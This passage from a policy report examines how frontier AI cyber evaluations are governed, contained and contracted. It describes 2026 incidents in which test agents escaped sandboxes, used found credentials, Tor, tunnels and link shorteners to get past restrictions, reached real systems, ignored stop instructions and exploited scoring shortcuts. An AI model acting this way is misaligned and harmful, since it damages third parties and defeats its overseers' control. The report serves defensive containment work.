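These frameworks have some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. It is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Another weakness is that companies can make violations less likely by promising little in their frameworks.

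*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how much companies promise. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four areas. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it adopted the best practices found across all twelve frameworks.

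| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Independent oversight was especially weak. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

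Those scores concern checks within the company, not the independence of outside testers, but internal checks matter for testing too. Someone must be able to stop a run that the evaluation team wants to finish, or ask whether last year's decision to allow internet access still makes sense. If everyone with that authority is also responsible for the release date, they may never raise either issue.

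The absolute scores are open to some doubt, because the criteria come from an earlier proposal by Campos, who also co-wrote the study. A company starting from a different model of risk management might score better on other criteria. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement, that they measured whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that a company's practice may differ from its written framework. Companies also revise their frameworks, and the scores apply to the 2025 versions. The zeros are harder to dismiss, because a framework either provides for internal audit or it doesn't. The large gap in governance also suggests that companies could improve quickly, since some of their competitors already have the practices they lack.

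The researchers also found that many companies avoid firm commitments by using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for major decisions like pausing development. The companies use "containment measures" to mean information security that prevents theft or self-exfiltration of the model. This focus, which the Code shares, does not cover protecting websites that an agent might attack during a test.

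### The international network's guidance

The international network of AI institutes, NAAIMES, finished its guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, the month of the incidents at AISI and Hugging Face. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends, for example, three separate sets of test items: a handful for exploring the model's behaviour, about 70 to 80 percent for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the reported result. Evaluators should also record whether safeguards were on or off and justify the choice, keep complete logs, and start with small runs to catch faults before a large one.

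The document excludes red-teaming, tests of a model's tendencies, and agentic evaluations. All the incidents of 2026 involved agentic evaluations. For agents, the document refers readers to other publications, including draft NIST guidance and a METR protocol.

The guidance recommends isolation mainly to keep cheating from distorting scores. A model might look up the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment, so the guidance advises evaluators to disable internet access "where not essential" and set up sandboxes carefully. Its glossary adds that a sandbox reduces security risks. This advice is sensible and comes closer to addressing the problem than anything in the Code.

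The network chose this narrow scope because it expects new evaluators to begin with automated tests and because best practice for agents was less settled. After an earlier network meeting in San Diego, AISI acknowledged that the field had not yet agreed on how to evaluate whole AI systems, as opposed to models alone. The network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance.

The network had already tested AI agents jointly. The UK, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). All of the network's ten members except the United States took part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) that the exercise was mainly meant to find problems in the testing method, and the models' scores were secondary.

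Singapore led the exercise's strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the strand on cyber security. The Singapore strand used 158 tasks, half on each risk, mostly adapted from public datasets. Two models acted as agents in nine languages. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators then checked the judgements.

In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send private data or money to a third party. Others were risky by accident, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

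The researchers ran into several difficulties of method:

- Few public tests for agents existed, so they had to rewrite questions meant for chatbots. "How can I do this" became "do this for me", and somebody had to supply the tools for doing it.
- Some existing tests used a language model to imitate the tools. The imitations gave different replies each time, which made comparisons between languages unreliable, so the team wrote fixed tools by hand.
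- Translating tools was harder than translating tasks, because the team had to decide which parts of the code a programmer in each country would really write in the local language.
- People could disagree about what a task intended, and therefore about what counted as safe behaviour. Some technical failures were impossible to score as either safe or harmful.

The cyber strand led to further analysis of how prompt wording affected results, and of bugs in the virtual machines (simulated computers) used in the tests. Both kinds of problem occurred again at AISI and Irregular in 2026, when a misconfigured prompt and a broken command contributed to agents taking unsanctioned actions.

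The Singapore strand used a simple form of containment in which every tool was synthetic and imitated an action, such as sending an email or a payment, without performing it. Seah and colleagues accepted that this made the test less realistic, but said it had the benefit of avoiding unexpected real-world effects. Institutes in the network had therefore thought about the danger before 2026 and found a good solution for one kind of test. Synthetic tools would be hard to use in long cyber exercises, where the agent writes its own tools and the tester wants to know whether they work.

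### The instruments compared

The table below covers EU, US federal and international instruments. It leaves out company frameworks, which vary by company, and state measures such as California's SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405, Illinois SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. "No rule" marks a cell that would otherwise be empty, and "Unpublished" means that a rule may exist but has not been published.

| Instrument | Outside testing | Access for the tester | Containment of the test | Incident notice | Tester's independence |
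|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required before release, with two exemptions | "Adequate"; includes the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | Sandboxes against self-exfiltration; no specific rule on harm to third parties | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement; no deadline for evaluators | No financial, operational or management dependence on the company |
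| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, by government | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Unpublished | Unpublished | Government agencies; the NSA helps set the standard and decides who meets it |
| CAISSI's agreements | Voluntary, by government | Often models with reduced or removed safeguards | Support for classified environments | Unclear | Government body |
| NAAIMES guidance | Advice for outside testers; no duty to use them | No rule | Advice to disable unneeded internet access and sandbox carefully | No rule | No rule |

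The containment column is the weakest. It has few entries, and none of the public ones calls for testers to confirm that an agent cannot reach third-party computers. The incident column has a gap for outside testers. They ran the environments in most of the 2026 cases, but the only public deadlines in the table apply to developers.

### Would any of these rules have prevented the incidents?

Probably not, going by the public rules in the table.

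Advice to disable unneeded internet access would not have helped at Irregular, because the customers thought it was already disabled. They needed a rule requiring someone to check. The network's advice to start with small runs and read the transcripts might have revealed the internet connection sooner. But the document excludes agentic tests, and the network finished it in July, after some of the intrusions had happened.

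AISI had opened the connection on purpose. Under the network's wording, it could have called the access essential and continued. The EU Code does not bind a British government institute, and its requirement for realistic elicitation would, if anything, have supported opening the connection.

The Code comes closest to addressing the Hugging Face case because it calls for both sandboxes and intrusion detection. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure as they escaped, and good intrusion detection might have caught them earlier. But OpenAI had isolated the agents, and the Code does not specify how strong isolation must be when the model inside is a skilled attacker.

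Reporting rules could prevent repeat incidents, though not the first one. If someone had noticed the January 2026 intrusion and warned Irregular's other customers, those customers could have checked their own tests months earlier. The Code would not have required that warning, because the reports it requires go to the AI Office and national authorities. OpenAI heard the news in July only because Anthropic told Irregular, which then told OpenAI.

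The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 and the testing practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October came too late to make a difference.

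## Classifying an evaluation and agreeing its terms

The public frameworks in force in mid-2026 classify models but not tests, so a developer can know that its model is dangerous without anyone having asked whether a particular test of it is dangerous too.

Anthropic has since set one of the few public criteria for classifying evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself. The rule is hard to misapply, because Anthropic knows before it hands over a model whether the model has been released and whether its cyber safeguards are reduced. But the rule is narrow and does not cover a biology test, or a test of a released model that holds somebody's working passwords.

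### Features that raise the risk

A fuller classification would look at eight features of the planned test:

- An unreleased model, whose tendencies the developer may not have finished studying.
- Reduced safeguards, which remove the classifiers that would block an attack on a real system.
- Internet access, whether or not the testers intend it.
- Live credentials, which let an agent act in someone's name without breaking into anything.
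- Long autonomous runs, which give an agent more time to drift from its task while nobody is looking.
- Many repetitions, which turn a rare event into a likely one.
- Many agents, which can pass accounts and tools to each other.
- Dangerous subject matter, where a correct answer is harmful in itself.

Few of these features are alarming alone. An agent with open internet access that only answers history questions poses little threat, as does a strong attacking agent on a properly sealed machine. The risk is roughly multiplicative. The expected number of outside incidents is roughly *N* × *p* × *q*, where *N* is the number of runs, *p* is the chance that an agent tries something unsanctioned in a run, and *q* is the chance that the attempt reaches a real system.

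The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of the sizes. Anthropic's July search found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, if runs are independent, the chance of at least one intrusion is about 35 percent in a series of 10,000 runs and about 0.5 percent in a series of 122. AISI counted ten runs in 122, though it included actions short of an intrusion. Its higher rate suggests that the open connection, the hard task and the agents' reuse of each other's work had raised both *p* and *q*. A checklist that flagged only large test series would have missed AISI's evaluation, and one that flagged only intended internet access would have missed Irregular's.

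A test's classification can depend on whether testers assign it before or after accounting for containment. Anyone filling in a form for the Irregular tests would have written "none" under internet access. It seems safer to classify a test on the assumption that its isolation might fail, before choosing the isolation. On that basis, almost every cyber test of a frontier model would count as high-risk, which is probably right for now. Anthropic already accepts this for its own pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards.

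A classification also becomes outdated, as AISI's judgement of open internet access did, so a test should be classified again for each new model, even if the rest of the test stays the same.

### How the danger differs by field

During a cyber test, the agent can itself harm people who don't know about the test. Anthropic says these tests are unusually likely to go wrong because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. But the danger travels through a network connection, which testers can cut.

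A chemistry or biology test usually has no such connection to cut. A model's explanation of how to make a toxic compound has no direct effect outside the test, but someone could steal, leak or carelessly publish the transcript. Containment therefore mostly means controlling who reads the output and where they store it. In an early account of its biology red-teaming, Anthropic shared its broad conclusions but withheld the details because it considered them highly sensitive. The stakes may be higher in biology, because a pathogen can spread by itself, while the harm from a chemical is limited by how much of it somebody produces and releases.

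Some tests ask volunteers to attempt laboratory work with a model's help, to measure "uplift", the assistance a model gives beyond what the person already knows. People and materials then become part of the hazard, and network isolation does little to reduce that risk. The testers need laboratory safety rules and harmless substitutes for the dangerous agent.

A self-replication test checks whether an agent could obtain computing power, copy itself there and keep running. The particular danger is that a copy keeps running after the testers stop the original. If the agent has copied only its surrounding software, the copy still needs the developer's servers to reach the model, so the developer can cut it off by cancelling its access key. But nobody can recall the model's weights once the agent has taken them. A careful tester would therefore keep the real weights out of the agent's reach and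 simulate any steps that affect the outside world, such as renting a server.

These fields can overlap. An agent that searches for a synthesis route and then orders the ingredients online poses the information risk of a chemistry test and also acts directly, as in a cyber test, so its testers need both kinds of containment.

### A chemistry test that depends on secrecy

Safeguards can look different outside cyber security, as they do for DualChem, a benchmark released in October 2026. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, developed it with CAISSI under a joint research agreement announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions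 are "dual-use", meaning that the same process could yield a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Their judgements of a question's danger often differed from the experts'. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dual-use, and whether they answered did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit in the way the researchers had expected.

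Scale has not published the questions. Max Fenkell, who runs the company's government relations, said this was for accuracy, because models learn widely distributed tests and their scores are then no longer very meaningful. Secrecy probably also has a safety benefit, though more for the answers than for the questions. If the best models are wrong a third of the time, a stolen transcript of their answers is an unreliable guide to making anything, but the same transcript with the experts' marking would be much more useful. Testers also can't rely on refusals to keep hazardous material out of their records, because models mostly answer even the questions they recognise as risky.

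Withholding test questions from the public does not always keep them from the model. ComplexDiscovery describes a test in which the American firm Frontier Security ran Kimi, a model from Moonshot AI, on benchmark software from AISI. The firm had blocked most of the web but left the code-sharing site GitHub reachable for software maintenance. The model copied the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answer key. Held-out questions prevent this kind of copying. But when testers question a commercial model over its developer's servers, the developer receives every question, so the test stays secret only if the developer agrees not to keep them.

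### From OpenAI's list to a written agreement

OpenAI's August list of matters to review, from internet access to incident reports, is a starting point for the terms of an agreement, but it contains no rules.

In September OpenAI set out principles for outside assessment, which call for clearly defined and agreed requests, access in proportion to the task, transparent methods, competent and independent evaluators, and responsible publication (Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*). In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The agreements cover embedded assessors' access to OpenAI's models, data and staff. As reported, neither step settles who approves an internet connection or what must end a run. Irregular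 is preparing a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI has said it will take part.

The contract for a penetration test, in which a company hires experts to attack its own systems, offers a template for AI evaluations. A commentary in SC Media, a cyber security publication, lists the usual terms: the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials, the stop conditions, a duty to notify the client if the tester encounters production data, and rules for keeping and destroying evidence. The template has a serious limitation because it relies on the consent of the target's owner, and the person most exposed in an AI test may not have agreed to anything.

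### What the agent may do

The agreement should list permitted actions as well as targets, and state whether an agent may open accounts, publish code, host files or contact people. In AISI's testing, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunnelling service, which makes a private machine reachable from the internet, to expose a server holding attack code meant for the test range. The arrangement did not work and the model had not attacked an outside company, but AISI still counted the action as unsanctioned because it involved real external services and the task did not require it.

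The same limits have to appear in the agent's prompt. Anthropic asks its partners to state targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. If the internet connection turns out to be open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still holds, but the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and the agent may then doubt whatever else it has been told. Anthropic and AISI also want testers to confirm that the task has a legitimate solution. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives evaluators another reason to do this, because it treats unsolvable tasks as a threat to the accuracy of scores.

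These terms can tightly limit the agent's actions and still leave the evaluator free to choose what to investigate. OpenAI has described its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which the teams apply their own methods.

Anthropic allows no internet access during evaluations by default. Where an evaluation needs it, the company works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. AISI now requires an active justification for access. Neither published policy identifies who signs the approval. The agreement should record the purpose of the connection and name a signatory on each side. They should decide on internet access and lowered safeguards together, because each was common practice at AISI and the problem came from combining them. Approval should also lapse when the model changes.

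Credentials that testers supply are easier to handle than those a model finds. Anthropic wants the key to the model's own service kept outside the test environment, where the agent cannot take it. But Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the OpenAI model in Irregular's test all used credentials they had found. A clause could forbid any use of found credentials outside the simulated network and require the tester to tell the owner, who can then cancel them.

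The stop conditions should include any breach of the limits on scope, at which point Anthropic's practices call for a run to end. A run should also end, as in a penetration test, if the agent comes into contact with real production data, or if it loses its intended target, as happened before two of the intrusions from Irregular's environment. The parties should agree how far a stop extends. After the alert on 28 July, AISI ended every related run and disabled internal access to its most capable models, which was sensible because agents had been leaving accounts for each other to use.

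### Evidence and notice

OpenAI's August list does not mention retained evidence, though its May 2026 playbook partly addresses it. The playbook asks evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the tasks, the model with its tools and safeguards, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. SC Media's columnist wants a dated record of each run that includes the environment version, the network rules actually in force, the targets, the safeguard settings, whether other customers shared the system, and where the evidence is stored.

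The first list helps a reader interpret a score, and the second helps an investigator find out who was exposed. A high-risk test needs both lists, because OpenAI's omits the network rules and SC Media's omits the budget. Full transcripts are useful too. When METR's reviewers examined a test of GPT-5.4, they found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting shortcuts. Removing those successes cut its estimated time horizon (the length of task it could complete) from about 13 hours to 6. Detailed traces are just as valuable after an accident. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions from the July intrusion.

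How long to keep evidence is a judgement, but less than a year looks too short because the January 2026 intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. Evaluators who fear that developers will study their tests could keep the transcripts themselves and give the developer only run identifiers, but they would have to open the relevant files after an incident.

Notice has to reach both the other party and the outsider. AISI contacted GitHub before publishing its account and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify affected users. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is a partial model. When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's software, a security engineer reviews the finding and the company then reports it privately, generally through the owner's preferred channel. Private reporting also suits an intrusion, but a victim whose database an agent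 has entered needs a warning before the review is finished.

### Liability and faults found later

Anthropic's practices, OpenAI's list and SC Media's proposals all leave out who pays an outsider for damage. A contract between developer and evaluator cannot take away the outsider's right to sue, but it can settle which of the two bears the cost. Dividing the cost by fault may be unworkable, since the open connection and the model's misalignment both contributed to what happened at AISI. A better clause would require that the outsider be compensated first and leave the developer and evaluator to divide the cost afterwards. It should also cap what a small evaluator owes, because only large companies will be able to afford to test if developers push all liability onto evaluators.

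Public authorities can act without such clauses. ITPro reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, but they suggest that a developer will struggle to treat accidents in testing as a private matter.

Ordinary contracts require an evaluator to notify a customer when something goes wrong in that customer's own test. The SC Media commentary proposes a further duty for defects that surface months later. The evaluator would have to notify every customer whose runs passed through the faulty environment, even if it found the fault during someone else's test. Customers could also ask the evaluator to match their past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result, which the commentary calls "retrospective mapping".

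The case for the right is strong where one supplier serves several competing developers, as Irregular does. The proposal largely avoids revealing one client's business to another, because a customer learns only about its own runs and a minor bug would not trigger the duty. The work involved is a stronger objection. An evaluator can answer a request only if it has recorded which configuration each run used, and the columnist concedes that reconstructing this afterwards is slow. But much of the point of the right is to give evaluators a reason to keep these records from the start.

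A matching duty on developers would make sense. AISI had relied on the models' alignment training, but Anthropic says it had already described biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. An unreleased model may have no system card, so its evaluators depend on what the developer chooses to tell them.

### Three tests compared

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure the cyber ability of an unreleased model with its classifiers off, and is considering three tests. In the first, the model answers a fixed set of written questions without tools. In the second, an agent attacks one vulnerable server with no internet connection. The third uses a cyber range with live internet access.

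| Term | Static question set | Offline capture-the-flag task | Internet-connected cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Ordinary, unless the answers are hazardous | High-risk | High-risk, with the strictest terms |
| Targets and actions | Written answers only | One named server | Named networks, a list of permitted online actions, no contact with strangers |
| Internet and safeguards | No internet; developer approves lowered safeguards | No internet; both sides approve lowered safeguards | Both sides approve the two together, for this model only |
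| Credentials | None | Invented ones that work only inside the task | Invented ones, plus accounts opened by the tester; no use of found ones |
| Stop conditions | A leak of questions or answers | Any outside connection; loss of the target | Any unlisted action; real production data; loss of the target |
| Evidence | Settings, scores and restricted transcripts | Full run record and transcripts | The same, plus all network traffic |
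| Notice | The other party | The other party and the owner of any system reached | The same, with contacts at likely outside services arranged beforehand |
| Liability | Breach of confidence | An agreed payer for outside damage | The same, with insurance in place before the start |
| Later faults | Notice if the questions had already leaked | Notice and mapping of past runs | Notice and mapping of past runs |

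The offline task counts as high-risk because its environment may not actually be offline. The question set would move up a class if it covered synthesis routes for toxic chemicals, and its terms would then require stricter secrecy but not stricter network controls.

The safest type of test may not support the claim an evaluator wants to make. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* notes that question sets can test refusals and specific knowledge but usually cannot establish offensive ability, and that capture-the-flag tasks suit narrow skills such as developing an exploit. A sensible rule is to use the least dangerous test that can support the claim, and to require anyone who wants a live range to explain what an offline task would miss.

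### Who decides when the parties disagree

At present the developer usually decides, because it controls the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest. There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with the developer, because it knows most about its model, can withdraw it at once, and will probably face any lawsuit. But it has an interest in favorable results, and it could cite safety to refuse a test it expects its model to fail.

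Evaluators know best what a measurement requires, and because they run the environment, they know, or should know, whether its controls work. Their weakness is an interest in realism, which led AISI to keep the internet connection open after the models had become too capable for it. A commercial evaluator may instead hesitate to contradict a customer.

A government body has no product to sell and may know about threats that the others don't. It is also the only one of the three with a duty to the public whose systems are at risk. However, AISI was the tester in one of the incidents. AISI also says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, and CAISI's agreements are voluntary too.

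The fairest arrangement is probably one in which either party could stop a run or refuse a riskier setting, but both would have to agree to raise the risk. For the most dangerous tests, a government body that is not running the test could hear disputes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, similarly recommends clear escalation mechanisms for embedded assessments.

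A veto would still let a developer block awkward tests without disclosing it, so the evaluator needs the right to report a refusal. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives it a similar right. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The same term would work when a developer refuses an internet connection. The developer would keep its veto, and readers would learn that the evaluator tested the model without the tools it had asked for. More than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) have called for openness about the terms of embedded evaluations, which would routinely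 make such refusals visible.

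## Isolating the test environment and checking the isolation

A developer and an evaluator can agree that a test will run offline and both wrongly believe that it does, as Anthropic and Irregular did for months. Anthropic's August 2026 practices for outside testers therefore ask them to isolate the test and to confirm that the isolation works.

### Anthropic's isolation rules

A frontier model normally runs on its developer's servers. The evaluator provides a separate, sandboxed machine to run the agent's commands. Each step of a run requires sending a message to the developer's servers and receiving a reply, so this kind of test can never be completely isolated.

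Anthropic wants every cyber evaluation to run in a hardened sandbox, one built to contain an agent that is trying to get out. OpenAI found in July that closing the internet connection is not enough against a strong attacker. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. It also has pre-release models attack its virtualisation software, which divides one physical computer into several simulated ones, so that engineers can fix the flaws the models find.

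By default, the sandbox should have no internet access, so that an agent that mistakes a real company for a fictional one cannot reach it. Anthropic permits only one outside connection, to the model's API, the interface through which software sends requests to the model. Testers can monitor this single connection much more easily than open internet traffic.

The API key, which authorises those requests, should stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic does not explain why, but there seem to be two good reasons. An agent with the key could run more copies of the model that would not appear in the tester's records. An outsider who obtained a key to a reduced-safeguard model could also use it to get help with attacks that the released version would refuse. A program outside the sandbox can add the key to each request so that the agent never sees it.

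Anthropic also wants testers to verify this configuration before every evaluation, because it may have changed since the last check. Of the rules, this one is the most likely to have caught the fault at Irregular.

The check has to cover more than the agent's own machine. In two of the Irregular incidents, the agent got online through a machine it was supposed to attack, so a test run only from the agent's own machine could have found nothing wrong. The check also has to cover supporting services such as DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. By then, OpenAI had known about the Hugging Face attack for two months and had been strengthening its controls.

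### Checks before a run

Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under evaluation attack the sandbox before the real runs begin. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape. Examining the configuration takes little effort and endangers nobody, but it can only reveal faults in the configuration itself. Trying to escape can also reveal where the actual sandbox differs from its configuration. Using the same model makes sense because a weaker one might miss a hole that the evaluated model would find.

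This probe is itself a high-risk evaluation. Anthropic wants people to supervise it closely, with no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first. The tester should instruct the model to stop and report if it gets out. In October, American agencies recommended a similar limit in voluntary practices for what the US government calls "super intelligence" (SI), meaning highly capable AI. They advise using AI to attack an organisation's controls only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

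Anthropic recommends probing the sandbox at length, since some evaluations involve thousands of runs and each run gives an agent another chance to find a weakness. The results still depend partly on the model's honesty, because a model that found a way out and didn't report it would make the sandbox look secure. Human testers and other models can reduce this risk, and the American agencies recommend testing controls with both people and AI.

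AISI had worked on these problems before its own incident. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred a human operator's identity, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. On 7 July it described using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search could not have prevented AISI's incident later that month, because the institute had opened the connection on purpose.

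Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution. A written solution is a start, but carrying it out in the finished environment is better and also tests the network and the target machines. The target has to stay available for the whole run, which it did not in one of the Irregular incidents. Testing the command for giving up would also be sensible, since it did not work in the January incident.

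Anthropic's rule of forbidding internet use in the prompt, instead of falsely stating that the agent has no access, also makes the result easier to interpret. An agent that goes online after being told not to has disobeyed, but one that was told it had no access may have been confused.

Specifying the target does not always keep agents away from real systems. Irregular gave its agents both the fictional company's name and its internal addresses, but in a handful of runs models still went after the real domain. Irregular now wants to recheck fictional names before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the designers choose the name. Designers could avoid this problem by using endings such as ".test", which are reserved so that nobody can register them, but an agent might infer from such an ending that it is in a test.

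A clear instruction can make an agent less likely to leave the test environment, but it cannot stop an agent that tries. Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a form on a live website despite instructions to stop before submitting it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

### How much internet access to allow

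A tester can block internet access, limit it to a short list of addresses, or open it fully for a particular test. Since the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all moved towards allowing less access.

The American agencies recommend a strict allowlist, with all permitted traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The gateway sits between the sandbox and the outside world, where it can refuse requests to unlisted addresses and record the rest. It would have prevented the attack on the real company in Irregular's test, unless someone had put the company's domain on the allowlist.

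An agent can still misuse the sites on an allowlist. Much of Mythos 5's activity at AISI took place on GitHub, which a tester might reasonably have allowed so that agents could download tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, the agent used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around GitHub's own restrictions. An allowlist would probably have blocked that part of the attack. But a list of addresses does not distinguish between downloading a program from GitHub and publishing one there, so the gateway has to restrict actions as well as destinations.

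Agents can also find ways around the restrictions. Anthropic reported that some of its models had used link-shortening services to get past limits in their web tools. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reduced its models' possible routes to the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack these services, and in almost every one they found vulnerabilities that gave them limited access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions, but each service left on an allowlist is probably still a place where an agent can look for a flaw.

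Testers can often avoid the choice by copying the useful part of the internet into the sandbox. When OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October, it gave its models stored web pages instead of live sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. An agent can search the stored pages without affecting anyone's website, though some tests become less realistic.

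Cutting every connection is harder, and OpenAI says that complete isolation is not currently feasible because some monitoring and testing need outside links. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, according to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. He doubted that the extra security would justify the cost. His argument applies to a large developer's whole operation and is weaker for one dangerous test. An evaluator that held the model on its own machines could disconnect a single room, but few developers are likely to hand over their most valuable model for this purpose.

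Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test because real attackers use the internet. It intended to discuss standards for this access in a promised white paper, but does not appear to have published it. The company, which was at the centre of several of the incidents, has not yet explained publicly which scenarios need a connection or what makes access "controlled". In its August statement, it did commit to documenting each test's setup and assumptions with customers, which directly addresses the misunderstanding with Anthropic.

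AISI's requirement to justify internet access is part of a wider overhaul. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on its security. It tightened its internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design. It could then resume most evaluation activity about two months after the incident, though it described the work as only a first phase.

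Requiring a justification for opening a connection is an improvement, but it does not make the connection safe. AISI had a justification in July as well, because it wanted agents to have the tools that an attacker would have. Anthropic's condition for pre-release models is stricter in this respect, because it also requires that testers can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. On 9 October, Anthropic went further for its internal evaluations and restricted live internet access until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

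It seems sensible to start with no internet access and a stored copy of whatever the agent needs. An allowlist is reasonable when testers can name the services and limit what the agent does on them. Open access is hard to defend unless the test is about behaviour on the live internet and the testers have already shown that they can stop a run in time.

### What a clean trial can show

Running an agent many times without seeing a breach does not prove that an environment is safe. Suppose that each run independently has a probability *p* of a breach, meaning that the agent reaches an outside system it should not. The chance of at least one breach in *n* runs is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1 percent, a series of 1,000 runs has about a 63 percent chance of at least one breach, which leaves about a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

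Suppose a tester makes 1,000 trial runs and sees no breach. The usual 95 percent standard rules out any value of *p* that would produce this result less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.3 percent, so the tester can conclude only that the true value is probably below that. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives about the same answer.) This is a weak result, because if *p* were 0.3 percent, the next 1,000 runs would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one breach.

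| Chance of a breach per run | At least one breach in 100 runs | In 1,000 runs | In 10,000 runs | Clean trial runs needed to show that the chance is no higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | about 3 million |

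A tester therefore needs about 3 million trial runs without a breach to show that the chance of a breach in 10,000 runs is at most 1 percent. Anthropic's July search covered less than a twentieth of that number.

Trial runs would also have been a poor way to find the fault at Irregular. Anthropic's July search found about one intrusion in 23,500 runs. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have shown no intrusions about 96 percent of the time. Breaches were rare mainly because agents rarely tried to attack anything outside the simulation, not because the connection was usually closed. A tester could have found the open connection in minutes by trying to reach an outside address from each machine.

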